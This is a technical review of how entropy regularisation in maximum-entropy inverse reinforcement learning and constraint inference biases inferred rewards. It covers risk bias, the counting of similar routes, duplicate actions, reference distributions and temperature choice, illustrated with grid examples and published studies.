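# Drawbacks of entropy regularisation in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and constraint inference

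## What is inferred from behaviour, and why entropy was added

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. They represent the goal as a reward, a number that scores every step of a task. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Inverse methods suit tasks that people can perform but cannot easily specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where a competent driver trades off speed, following distance and lane changes but could hardly write down the weight given to each. Constraint inference, a newer, related method, takes the reward as known and infers which rules kept the demonstrator (the person or agent whose behaviour is on record) from collecting more of it.

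Inverse reinforcement learning and constraint inference both need a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a reward leads to behaviour. In a very common model, the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, measured as entropy. The bonus makes the mathematics tractable, but it is also an assumption about the demonstrator. If that assumption is false, the model is misspecified, and the inferred reward or constraint can be wrong.

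### The inverse problem on a small grid

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards. A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions.

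A delivery robot on a three-by-three grid starts in the left cell of the middle row and must reach the right cell of that row. A puddle fills the cell between them. One-way lanes leave three routes: straight through the puddle in two steps, around the top in four, or around the bottom in four. Each step gives a reward of −1, and entering the puddle gives a further −k. Every trip ends, so γ can be 1. The total reward is then −2 − k for the straight route and −4 for either detour, so an optimal robot goes around whenever k exceeds 2. An observer who sees only the trips wants to know k.

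### Two kinds of ambiguity

If the robot always goes around, the trips show only that k is at least 2. A puddle cost of 3 explains them as well as a cost of 300. So does a reward of zero everywhere, under which every route is optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used the term degeneracy for the existence of a large set of rewards that make the observed policy optimal. They proposed a heuristic that picks the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for a fit as a set of linear inequalities, which a reward of zero always satisfies. If any reward makes the policy strictly better than the alternatives, infinitely many do, even when rewards that differ only in scale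 are counted as one. Some policies are optimal only under a reward of zero. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, still introduce the inverse problem as inherently ill-posed.

Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem by looking for a policy that performs well instead of the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance or collisions. A policy's expected return is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, the average totals of those features along its trajectories. Two policies with equal feature expectations earn equal returns whatever the weights are, and if the feature expectations differ by at most ε, so do the returns (for a weight vector of length at most 1). Their algorithm chooses weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin,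 computes the optimal policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin is at most ε. It can then mix the policies it has found by drawing one at random at the start of each trajectory. Abbeel and Ng state that this need not recover the demonstrator's reward.

Matching features does not determine a single policy either. Suppose the robot makes ten trips, two of them through the puddle, and averages 3.6 steps and 0.2 puddle entries per trip. Any model that sends 20% of trips through the puddle matches both averages, whether the other 80% go above the puddle, below it, or in any mixture of the two. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) noted that earlier work had not settled which reward to infer from a given policy, or which policy to choose given the feature expectations. They used entropy to choose the policy.

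### Deriving the maximum-entropy model

The entropy of a distribution P over trajectories is

H(P) = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ),

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories. It is zero when one trajectory is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The principle of maximum entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues took from E. T. Jaynes's work of 1957, picks the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known averages. On the grid, sending every detour over the top gives an entropy of 0.50, while splitting the detours evenly gives 1.05. The even split wins, because nothing in the features favours the top.

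The derivation is short. Write f(τ) for the feature totals of a trajectory and f̃ for the demonstrator's averages. The task is to maximise H(P) while Σ P(τ) f(τ) equals f̃ and the probabilities sum to 1. Attach a vector of multipliers θ to the feature condition and a multiplier λ to the sum:

L = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + θ·(Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̃) + λ(Σ P(τ) − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives

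−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0,

so P(τ) equals exp(θ·f(τ)) times a factor that is the same for every trajectory. That factor has to make the probabilities sum to 1, which fixes it at 1/Z, where Z = Σ exp(θ·f(τ)) is the partition function. Hence

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z.

This problem does not include a reward, but Ziebart and colleagues interpreted its multipliers θ as reward weights. Under this interpretation, trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable, and a trajectory's probability increases exponentially with its reward.

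The same formula has a second origin. Let the demonstrator choose a distribution over trajectories so as to maximise expected reward plus α times entropy, where α is the temperature. The same differentiation yields

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)/α) / Z,

which agrees with the first result when R(τ) = α θ·f(τ). Only the ratio R/α appears, so the demonstrations cannot tell a demonstrator with strong preferences and a high temperature from one with weak preferences and a low temperature. Ziebart and colleagues in effect fix α at 1.

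The two derivations of this formula justify different things. Under Jaynes's principle, the observer should assume no more than the averages imply. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, support this with a game-theoretic argument: if an adversary can choose the true distribution from all those consistent with the data, the maximum-entropy choice minimises the observer's expected log loss. The second derivation assumes that the demonstrator gains from randomising. The first is enough for an observer who only wants to predict trips, but reading θ as the demonstrator's preferences relies on the second, and an argument about the observer's ignorance cannot show that its assumption is true.

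The formula also assumes deterministic dynamics, where each action has one certain outcome. When outcomes are random, some of a trajectory's randomness comes from the environment. Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation for that case, and later work used causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the actions. Discounting is a smaller complication. Gleave and Toyer show that for γ below 1 the analogous expression is a discounted likelihood, which is no longer a proper probability distribution.

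To fit the weights, one maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. Their average log-likelihood is θ·f̃ − log Z, and its gradient is

f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ),

the demonstrator's feature averages minus the model's. It vanishes when the two match, so maximum likelihood and maximum entropy lead to the same answer.

On the grid, the cost of a step is fixed at 1 and α = 1. Fitting starts from k = 2, where all three routes are worth −4 and the model predicts that a third of trips go through the puddle. The demonstrator went through it on only a fifth of trips, so the gradient increases k until it reaches 2 + log 2, about 2.69, where the routes have probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. If only the assumed temperature changes, to α = 0.1, the same ten trips give a k of about 2.07.

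### The soft Bellman equations

Listing every trajectory is easy with three routes and hopeless on a road map, because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Dynamic programming avoids the list by working backwards from the end of the task. In the ordinary Bellman equations, the value of a state is the value of its best action. The soft version replaces that maximum with a smoothed one:

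Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α), summed over the actions a

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

Here E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. The resulting policy, called soft-optimal, maximises discounted reward plus α times the entropy of the actions. Gleave and Toyer derive these equations, with α = 1, from the causal-entropy version of the feature-matching problem. Their learning loop solves the equations for the current weights, computes the feature expectations of the resulting policy, and moves the weights a little along the gradient.

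A choice between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0 shows the role of α. At α = 0.1, the soft-optimal policy picks the worse action about once in 22,000 choices. At α = 1, it picks the better action 73% of the time, and at α = 10 only 52% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. The value of the state also rises with α, from almost exactly 1 at α = 0.1 to 1.31 at α = 1 and 7.44 at α = 10. It can exceed the value of the best action because it includes the entropy bonus.

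The bonus also makes a state more valuable simply because more options lie beyond it. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. In the soft equations, the junction at the end of the shared stretch has two good continuations, which add α log 2 to its value, so the policy takes that stretch two times out of three.

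A Boltzmann-rational policy instead picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the ordinary value without an entropy bonus. It therefore splits evenly at the first fork, giving the lone path 50% and the other two 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues considered this a defect because they thought paths with equal rewards should be equally likely. Whether people choose that way is an empirical question, and a driver who decides at each junction might well produce the 50–25–25 pattern. Ziebart and colleagues also note that in tasks with no time limit, the maximum-entropy model's Z can fail to converge even when every state has a negative reward, because the number of long, wandering trajectories can grow faster than their probability shrinks.

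### When the missing piece is a constraint

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s,a) and a budget ε. The policy must keep its expected total of discounted cost at or below ε while it maximises reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two cases. Under a hard constraint the budget equals the lowest cost any trajectory can have, usually zero, so the costly states and actions are off limits altogether. A soft constraint has a larger budget and tolerates some costly trajectories as long as the average stays within it. (Readers who go to the survey should know that it writes the weight on entropy as 1/α. Its α is the inverse temperature, for which β is the more common symbol.)

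In the example of the robot's ten trips, suppose the puddle does the robot no harm, so k = 0, but its owner allows at most one trip in five through it. A perfectly optimal robot with no preference for randomness would use the whole allowance and drive through the puddle on exactly 20% of its trips. The maximum-entropy observer described earlier would infer from the same record a puddle cost of 2.69 instead of 0.

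Since rewards and constraints can substitute for each other in this way, most work on constraint inference assumes that the reward is known. Scobee and Sastry (2019) established this approach in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start from a nominal model of the environment and a nominal reward, then look for the hard constraints on states, actions or features that most increase the likelihood of the demonstrations under the maximum-entropy model. Roughly, if a high-reward route never appears in the demonstrations, its absence counts as evidence that it is forbidden.

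Knowing the reward rules out some explanations of the robot's behaviour but can still leave more than one. If the robot only ever goes over the top, a ban on the centre cell explains why it avoids the short route. A ban on the centre cell and the whole bottom row explains this too, and also explains why the robot never goes along the bottom. A common approach, described by Liu and colleagues, is to choose the smallest set of constraints that accounts for the behaviour.

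A large enough penalty can produce the same trips as a ban, but the choice between them matters when the environment changes. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the shortest path is worth 10, the next best is a longer path worth 9, and the demonstrator always takes the longer one. Either a ban on one state along the shortest path or a penalty of 1.5 for entering that state would explain this. If the longer path is worth only 8 in a new environment, an agent with the learned penalty values the shortest path at 8.5 and takes it, entering the state that the demonstrator avoided. An agent with the learned ban still takes the longer path.

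### What entropy buys

Maximum entropy solves the original problem that too many distributions match the same features. Entropy is strictly concave in P, so exactly one of the matching distributions over trajectories maximises it. The reward, however, remains ambiguous. On the grid, a trip has either four steps and no puddle entry or two steps and one entry, so the number of steps determines the number of entries. A step penalty of 1 with a puddle penalty of 2.69 therefore gives the same probabilities as a step penalty of 5 with a puddle penalty of 10.69. The step penalty was fixed at 1 by choice, because no data from this grid could determine it.

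Tolerance of mistakes is probably the larger practical gain. Under strict optimality, a robot that sometimes goes through the puddle and sometimes takes a detour must be indifferent between them, so k must be exactly 2, whether it went through the puddle twice in ten trips or eight times. The maximum-entropy likelihood uses these frequencies. It also gives every feasible trajectory some probability, so a single mistake cannot rule out an otherwise sensible reward. Gleave and Toyer stress this for human data, since people often deviate from the optimum in complex tasks. Ziebart and colleagues argue similarly against maximum margin planning, which looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats all alternatives by a clear margin. The method has difficulty when no such reward exists, which is often the case if the demonstrator is imperfect or the model leaves out part of what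 the demonstrator responds to.

The optimisation is also well behaved when the dynamics are deterministic and the reward is linear in the features. The negative log-likelihood is then convex in θ, so gradient methods do not get stuck in a poor local solution. But if the demonstrator is very consistent, as when the robot never enters the puddle, no finite k matches its record exactly, and fitting increases k without limit unless large weights are penalised. The convexity guarantee does not cover neural-network rewards. Gleave and Toyer point out that these rewards also lose the feature-matching justification, though they appear to work well in practice.

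Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS traces they collected from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They treated the road network as a deterministic process with over 300,000 road segments as states. The features were 22 counts of road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips, then used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from origin and destination alone.

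| Model | Average share of route distance matched | Routes at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Boltzmann-rational, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann-rational, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

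The maximum-entropy model performed best on all three measures of predictive accuracy, and the differences were statistically significant. It did substantially better than assuming the fastest route. Its lead over the Boltzmann-rational model was about one percentage point in matched distance and two points in closely matched routes, with a clearer lead in log probability. Road travel also suits the method, since a driver who turns left reliably ends up on the road to the left. Ziebart and colleagues limited the candidates to a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which keeps most of the wandering trajectories out of Z. They could not check the learned costs for accuracy, because the drivers' true costs for a mile of local road or a hard left turn were unknown.

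## Choosing which entropy to maximise

The entropy of n equally likely outcomes is log n, so at α = 1 the bonus is 0.69 for two outcomes and 1.39 for four. These bonuses are large relative to the step penalty of 1 on the delivery robot's grid. The number of outcomes depends on which entropy the observer chooses and how the observer describes the task. It rises when the environment is random, and when the description contains several near-identical routes or several actions that do the same thing.

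The entropy bonus becomes a penalty in the inferred reward. The maximum-entropy model predicts that the demonstrator will favour choices with many outcomes. A demonstrator without this preference makes those choices less often than predicted, and the fitting procedure can only account for the difference by lowering the reward for those choices.

### Randomness from the environment

Suppose a robot chooses between a safe action that always earns 0 and a risky action that earns +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both earn 0 on average, so a demonstrator who cares about average reward should be indifferent between them. But trajectory entropy treats the two results of the risky action as separate trajectories. If the robot takes the risky action with probability p, the trajectory entropy is the entropy of that choice plus p log 2. This is highest at p = 2/3, so the model takes the risky action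 twice as often as the safe one.

Gleave and Toyer explain the preference by splitting trajectory entropy into two parts. The first is causal entropy, the entropy of the actions given the states seen so far. The second is the entropy of the state transitions, which comes from the environment's dynamics. The demonstrator can raise the second only by choosing actions with uncertain results.

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues used a different formula for random environments. They assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour, and approximated a trajectory's probability as exp(R(τ))/Z times the probability of its state transitions. An action's weight is then the average of exp(reward) over its possible results. The safe action, which earns 0, has weight 1. The risky action, which earns +1 or −1 with equal probability, has weight (e + 1/e)/2 = 1.54, so the odds are 1.54 to 1 in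 its favour. This advantage depends on how far apart the rewards are, and having more outcomes does not by itself increase it. It would vanish if both results of the risky action earned 0, and the odds would rise to about 10 to 1 if they earned +3 and −3.

The approximation can also make lucky outcomes more likely than any policy could. In the example with +1 and −1, it assigns a probability of 53% to the trajectory in which the robot takes the risk and wins, although even a policy that always takes the risk wins only half the time. Gleave and Toyer describe this as letting the agent choose a lucky transition at a penalty of minus the logarithm of its probability, here log 2. They illustrate it with a robot that can reach a goal worth 1 by a sure path of two steps, or gamble on a shortcut that leads half the time to the goal and half the time to a state worth −100. For a small enough discount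 factor (below about 0.31, if the trip ends on arrival), the model makes the gamble more likely than the sure path. The size of the loss hardly matters, because exp(−10) and exp(−100) are both practically zero.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed both effects by maximising the causal entropy alone. The practical difference is one line of the dynamic programme. Let Z(s) be the sum of exponentiated rewards over everything that can follow state s. At α = 1 and without discounting, the weight of an action is

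2008: log Z(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[Z(s′)]

2010: log Z(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[log Z(s′)]

where E averages over the next state. The second line is the soft Bellman equation from the previous section. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the 2008 rule can overrate a gamble but cannot underrate one.

| Rule | Bonus for the risky action | Odds, risky to safe |
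|---|---|---|
| Trajectory entropy | 0.69 | 2 to 1 |
| 2008 approximation | 0.43 | 1.54 to 1 |
| Causal entropy | 0 | 1 to 1 |

For a demonstrator who takes the risk half the time, these bonuses are also the errors in the inferred reward. An observer who uses the 2008 rule concludes that the demonstrator values the risky action 0.43 less than the safe one. If the observer knows that the loss has a reward of −1 and infers only the value of the win, they estimate it as 0.49 instead of 1.

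Unlike the older treatment, causal entropy also keeps the worst-case guarantee on log loss when states are revealed one at a time. The 2010 paper says less about how large the risk bias is in practice. Its helicopter experiment used five noisy hovering trajectories of 100 steps each and compared causal entropy with maximum margin planning, not with the 2008 model.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide some indirect evidence. They kept the 2008 distribution but computed its averages exactly, unlike the original algorithm. They tested it on FrozenLake, a 16-cell benchmark in which an agent crosses slippery ice and moves partly at random. To measure error, they took the optimal policies for the true and learned rewards and summed the difference in their true value over all states. With 50 demonstrations, the error averaged 55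 for the exact algorithm and 634 for the original. Inexact averaging explains that gap more than random movement does, since the original algorithm also did worse than a simple shortest-path rule on taxi routes in Porto, where the road network is deterministic.

Even an optimal policy reaches the goal on FrozenLake in only about 82% of episodes. The exact algorithm's error did not fall to zero as demonstrations accumulated, but it did when Snoswell and colleagues removed the failed episodes. A model that treats chance outcomes as partly the agent's choice would produce this pattern, because accidental slips would count as evidence about what the agent wants. They did not run causal entropy on the same data, which would have tested this explanation.

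For a small task with known transition probabilities, there is little reason to use anything but causal entropy. The choice is harder for larger tasks. Gleave and Toyer point out that guided cost learning, which estimates Z from sampled trajectories, is based on the trajectory model and is sound only for deterministic environments. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward to tell demonstrations from generated behaviour, can be based on causal entropy, but many of its main results also require deterministic environments.

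### Counting similar routes

In a deterministic example, the robot has one route to the left of an obstacle and three to the right, all equally good. The maximum-entropy model assigns each route a probability of 25%, so it predicts that the robot goes left a quarter of the time. If the demonstrator thinks of the choice as left or right and goes left half the time, the observer wrongly infers that the left route has some extra reward x. Solving exp(x)/(exp(x) + 3) = 1/2 gives x = log 3, or about 1.10.

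Maximising causal entropy instead does not correct the error in a deterministic environment. Transition entropy is zero there, and Gleave and Toyer prove that the maximum-entropy and maximum-causal-entropy models assign the same probability to every trajectory. The error also has no fixed upper limit. It is log 10, or about 2.30, with ten variants on the right, and dividing the same floor into finer cells will usually create more variants on the side with more space.

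Economists met this problem long ago in models of choice between discrete options, where adding a duplicate of one option takes probability from all the others. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, argue that it is worse for trajectories, which lie in a continuous space and nearly always have close neighbours. Their model, LESS (for "limiting errors due to similar selections"), divides each trajectory's weight by the density of similar trajectories around it:

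P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / Σ s(τ,τ′),

where the sum runs over all candidate trajectories τ′. The similarity s is a bell-shaped function of the distance between two trajectories' features. In the example, the left route has density 1 and each right-hand route has density 3, so the right-hand routes share the weight of one option and the model predicts left 50% of the time. The width of the bell matters. If it is very wide, all trajectories count as similar and have the same density. If it is very narrow, each distinct trajectory resembles only itself. Both extremes lead back to the maximum-entropy model, except that a narrow bell still groups exact duplicates. Bobu and colleagues set the width automatically, by choosing the value that best fits the distribution of features in a sample of trajectories.

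Bobu and colleagues tested the model on 80 people recruited online, 77 of whom passed an attention check. One group chose between two symmetric routes around an obstacle on a grid, and 47.5% went left. The other group had two extra routes on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the original. The maximum-entropy model (which the researchers call the Boltzmann model, although it applies to whole trajectories) predicts from the first group's choices that 23% of the second group will go left. LESS predicts 47.5%, and the observed share was 41%.

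That differs significantly from 23% but not from 47.5%. The second group had only 37 people, so a rough 95% interval runs from 25% to 57%, and the result is consistent with the extra routes having a modest effect or none. A maximum-entropy observer would infer from the first group that the left route's reward is 0.10 lower than the right's, and from the second that it is 0.73 higher, although nothing about the left route changed between the groups. A LESS observer would infer differences of −0.10 and −0.36, and sampling error can easily explain the gap between them. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicts.

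Bobu and colleagues then tested how the choice of model affects inference. They simulated demonstrators on a grid with two objects, using eight rewards and 150 random seeds for each. Whether the demonstrators followed LESS or the maximum-entropy model, inferring the reward with the same model worked better than using the other. These simulations cannot show which model people follow, so the case for LESS rests on the small user study.

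The simulations also show how the maximum-entropy model goes wrong. If a demonstration lies among many similar alternatives, the large normalising sum makes it look improbable under every reward, and the observer learns too little from it. The observer learns too much from a demonstration in a sparse region. In one case, the maximum-entropy observer gave almost no weight to two trajectories that passed close to the lower obstacle, because they lay in a denser region than the others, and became confident that the robot should avoid both obstacles. This happened to be correct, but Bobu and colleagues note that the observer would have been confidently wrong if those two trajectories had been in the sparse region instead.

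A real robot arm with seven joints has too many possible trajectories to list, so the observer must estimate the normalising sum from a sample. In a study by Bobu and colleagues, twelve people guided such an arm as it carried a mug, keeping it low over a table, away from a laptop or away from their own bodies. The researchers repeated each inference with ten different samples of trajectories and measured how much the conclusions varied. With a single demonstration of the laptop task, LESS was more consistent than the maximum-entropy model for samples of 10, 30 and 100 trajectories, but the difference disappeared at 300. The table task showed a similar trend. When they pooled all twelve demonstrations, the maximum-entropy model was more consistent, probably because the few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated every time. The study could not test whether the more consistent conclusions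 were also more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

LESS needs features that capture what the demonstrator considers similar. In a further simulation, the demonstrators also judged similarity by a route's average position, a feature unknown to the observer, and LESS still did better than the maximum-entropy model. Bobu and colleagues warn against relying on this result, because if a hidden feature makes every option distinct to the demonstrator, the demonstrator's choices approach those the maximum-entropy model predicts.

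Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn from the demonstrations how much an overlap counts. They return to three equally good paths, two of which share their first stretch. If those two are separate only for a very short distance at the end, a traveller would hardly consider them different routes, and probabilities of 50% for the separate path and 25% for each of the others seem more reasonable than a third each. Their model multiplies the entropy at each state s by a weight μ(s), learned together with the reward, which in effect gives each state its own temperature. With μ = 1 at the junction where the two overlapping paths split, each of the three paths gets a third. With μ = 0.5 the separate path gets 41% and the others 29% each, and as μ approaches 0 the probabilities approach 50%, 25% and 25%.

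On 1,832 taxi trips, Mai and colleagues predicted μ from the number of links into and out of each road segment and from a measure of overlap. The share of test routes that the model matched to at least 90% rose from 63.5% to 67.1%. The total log probability of the test trips rose from −566 to −523, which makes the average trip about 12% more probable. On a simulated five-by-five grid, the log probability rose far more, from −533 to −242, but this is weaker evidence about overlap because the demonstrator followed an optimal policy without deliberate randomness. A model that can lower the temperature state by state should fit such behaviour better whether or not routes overlap.

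### Is equal probability per path a virtue?

A Boltzmann-rational policy can assign different probabilities to equally good paths. Ziebart and colleagues attributed this to label bias, a known defect of models that label sequences one step at a time. Each path competes for probability only with the alternatives at the current fork, not with paths that branched off earlier. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (Arora, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) repeats this argument to justify building on maximum entropy when a demonstrator switches between several rewards. Its method outperformed two earlier ones in a simulated onion-sorting task, but it also grouped the demonstrations differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of label bias.

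The Boltzmann-rational policy can make the worst path the most likely. Suppose the separate path is worth 0 and each of the two overlapping paths is worth 0.5. At α = 1, the policy gives the separate path a probability of 38% and each of the better paths 31%, while the maximum-entropy model gives them 23% and 38% respectively. The policy's probabilities can also depend on the direction of travel. Its 50–25–25 split between three equally good paths holds only on the way out. If all three separate immediately on the way back, it gives each a third. There is no obvious reason why a driver's tastes should depend on direction in this way.

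But avoiding label bias does not make it correct to count every route equally. Moving the forks does not change the maximum-entropy probabilities, but adding variants of a route does. Variants can leave the Boltzmann-rational policy's probabilities unchanged, but only if they branch off late. In the obstacle example, this policy predicts left 50% of the time if the three right-hand routes share their first step. If all four routes separate at the start, it predicts left 25% of the time, the same as the maximum-entropy model. Both models depend on how the observer represents the routes, and neither includes information about which routes the demonstrator regards as different.

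In the Pittsburgh taxi study, the maximum-entropy model's advantage in log probability over the Boltzmann-rational model corresponds to a factor of about 2.9 in probability per route. Part of this advantage may arise because the maximum-entropy model spread its probability over a restricted set of reasonably good routes, which raises the probability of every route in the set. The taxi data of Mai and colleagues support some discount for overlap, and the participants in Bobu and colleagues' study behaved much more as if the three right-hand routes were one option than three. Label bias is therefore a good reason to reject the Boltzmann-rational model for some route choices, but it does little to justify trusting a reward that depends on the number of paths.

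### Open areas and duplicate actions

Small bonuses add up when the demonstrator can collect them at every step. Suppose the robot chooses once between staying in an open area and staying in a corridor. Its reward depends only on the region, and γ = 0.9. In the open area, four actions are available and all have the same effect. The corridor allows only one. With equal rewards, the soft value of the open area is higher by

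log 4 + 0.9 log 4 + 0.81 log 4 + … = log 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 13.9.

If the robot enters its region one step after choosing, the odds in favour of the open area are 4^9, or about 262,000, to 1. An indifferent demonstrator chooses each region half the time, and the observer can match this only by assigning the corridor log 4, or 1.39, more reward at every step. A larger γ makes the model's predictions more extreme but does not change this per-step error.

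The error can make the observer infer the reverse of the true preference. Suppose the open area is truly better by 1 per step, and the demonstrator chooses by ordinary values, without an entropy bonus, at α = 1. The ordinary value of the open area is higher by 10, and the demonstrator picks it with odds of about 8,100 to 1. With enough demonstrations to measure those odds, the maximum-entropy observer infers a difference of 1 − 1.39 = −0.39 and concludes that the corridor is better.

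Duplicate actions are harmless if every state has the same number of them and the task never ends, because they raise the value of all states equally. In a task that the robot can finish, they reward delay. With a step penalty of 1, four equivalent ways of standing still earn an entropy bonus of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, a net gain of 0.39 per wasted step, and without discounting the sum Z diverges. In practice, the number of actions often varies between states because walls and obstacles remove options. The same mechanism can push predicted behaviour away from the boundary of a forbidden area.

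Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed maximising the entropy of the next state instead of the action. Four actions with the same result then earn nothing extra. A simple identity shows what this gains and what it costs:

entropy of the next state = entropy of the action + entropy of the next state given the action − entropy of the action given the next state.

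The last term measures redundancy, the uncertainty about the action that remains once the result is known. In the open area it is log 4, which exactly cancels the bonus. The middle term is the environment's randomness, which brings back the preference for risky actions that causal entropy removed. Baram and colleagues focus on the redundancy term, which their algorithms reduce. They tested the algorithms on a synthetic task, Atari games and simulated robots, where the reward is known, so their results do not show how much the algorithms would improve an inferred reward.

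### Correcting the count with a reference distribution

Snoswell and colleagues derive the 2008 model in a way that makes its counting rule explicit. Instead of maximising entropy, they minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(τ) log(p(τ)/q(τ)),

which measures how far the model's distribution p departs from a reference distribution q. The model still has to match the demonstrator's feature averages. The same Lagrangian steps as before lead to

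P(τ) = q(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z.

When all paths have the same reward, the prediction is the reference q, which therefore describes how an indifferent demonstrator would behave. The 2008 model corresponds to a q that contains only the environment's transition probabilities, so in a deterministic environment every path has the same reference weight. This derivation replaces the heuristic argument of 2008 with an exact one, but the risk bias remains because p can still make favourable transitions more likely than they are in the environment.

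An older method, relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, multiplies the transition probabilities by those of a baseline policy π₀. Snoswell and colleagues note that the two methods agree if all trajectories have the same length and π₀ is uniform, but every state must also have the same number of actions. If the number varies, a uniform baseline changes the result, which corrects the open-area example. Four actions with a baseline probability of 1/4 each together count as much as one action with probability 1, so the false preference of 1.39 for the corridor disappears.

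Routes can be handled in the same way. If q gives the left route 1/2 and each right-hand route 1/6, a demonstrator who goes left half the time reveals no preference, and the false reward of 1.10 becomes 0. LESS fits this scheme exactly, with a reference proportional to one over the density of similar trajectories. To correct for duplicates and chance together, the observer can apply the baseline inside the causal recursion, which changes the soft value to

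V(s) = α log Σ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α)

and leaves the average over next states outside the logarithm.

A reference is still an assumption about the demonstrator. If the demonstrator treats the four routes as separate and goes left a quarter of the time, the corrected model infers that left is worse by 1.10, an error as large as the one the correction was meant to remove. A uniform baseline at each state also no longer guarantees that equally good paths are equally likely. In the example with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, it reproduces the Boltzmann-rational split of 38%, 31% and 31%. When the reward can take any value for each route, the reference cannot be inferred from the demonstrations, because an opposite change in the reward can cancel any change in log q.

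Snoswell and colleagues suggest that other references could encode prior preferences, but they did not test any. Separate evidence about q has to come from behaviour where the observer already knows the differences in reward. One way to get it, suggested by the control group of Bobu and colleagues, is to record choices between a few clearly distinct routes, then add variants that leave the reward unchanged and see how the choices shift. If the choices shift in proportion to the number of variants, the uniform count is right for that demonstrator. If they hardly shift, the variants should share the weight of a single route.

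## Setting the temperature and matching the demonstrator

After choosing an entropy, the observer has to choose its weight, the temperature α. In the soft-optimal model, the log-odds between two actions equal the gap between their soft values divided by α:

log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)) / α

The observer can estimate the log-odds between two actions by counting the demonstrator's choices, but the log-odds determine only the ratio of the gap in value between the actions to the temperature α. If the demonstrator picks one action 99 times in 100, the log-odds are log 99, or about 4.6, so the gap is 4.6α. The gap is 4.6 if α = 1 and 0.46 if α = 0.1, and recording more of the same choices does not help the observer decide which value of α is right.

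### Demonstrators who never deviate

When the demonstrator picks the same action every time, the estimated log-odds are infinite at any temperature. Algorithms still return a finite gap if something in them limits the reward, and that limit then determines the size of the gap. A common method is to add a small constant to the count of every action. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) does this to build a starting point for its algorithm. With a constant of 1, a record of 100 identical choices between two actions gives a gap of log 101, or 4.6, at α = 1. With a constant of 0.01, the same record gives 9.2. A prior has a similar effect. If the observer's prior on the gap is normal and centred on zero, the most probable gap for the same record is 3.4 with a standard deviation of 1 and 7.2 with a standard deviation of 10.

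The inferred penalties also depend on the amount of data. Suppose the delivery robot passes a puddle 10,000 times and broken glass 100 times, and never enters either. With a temperature of 1, the inferred penalty is 9.2 for the puddle and 4.6 for the glass. The puddle's penalty is higher because the robot passed it more often. The robot's true penalty may well be higher for the glass.

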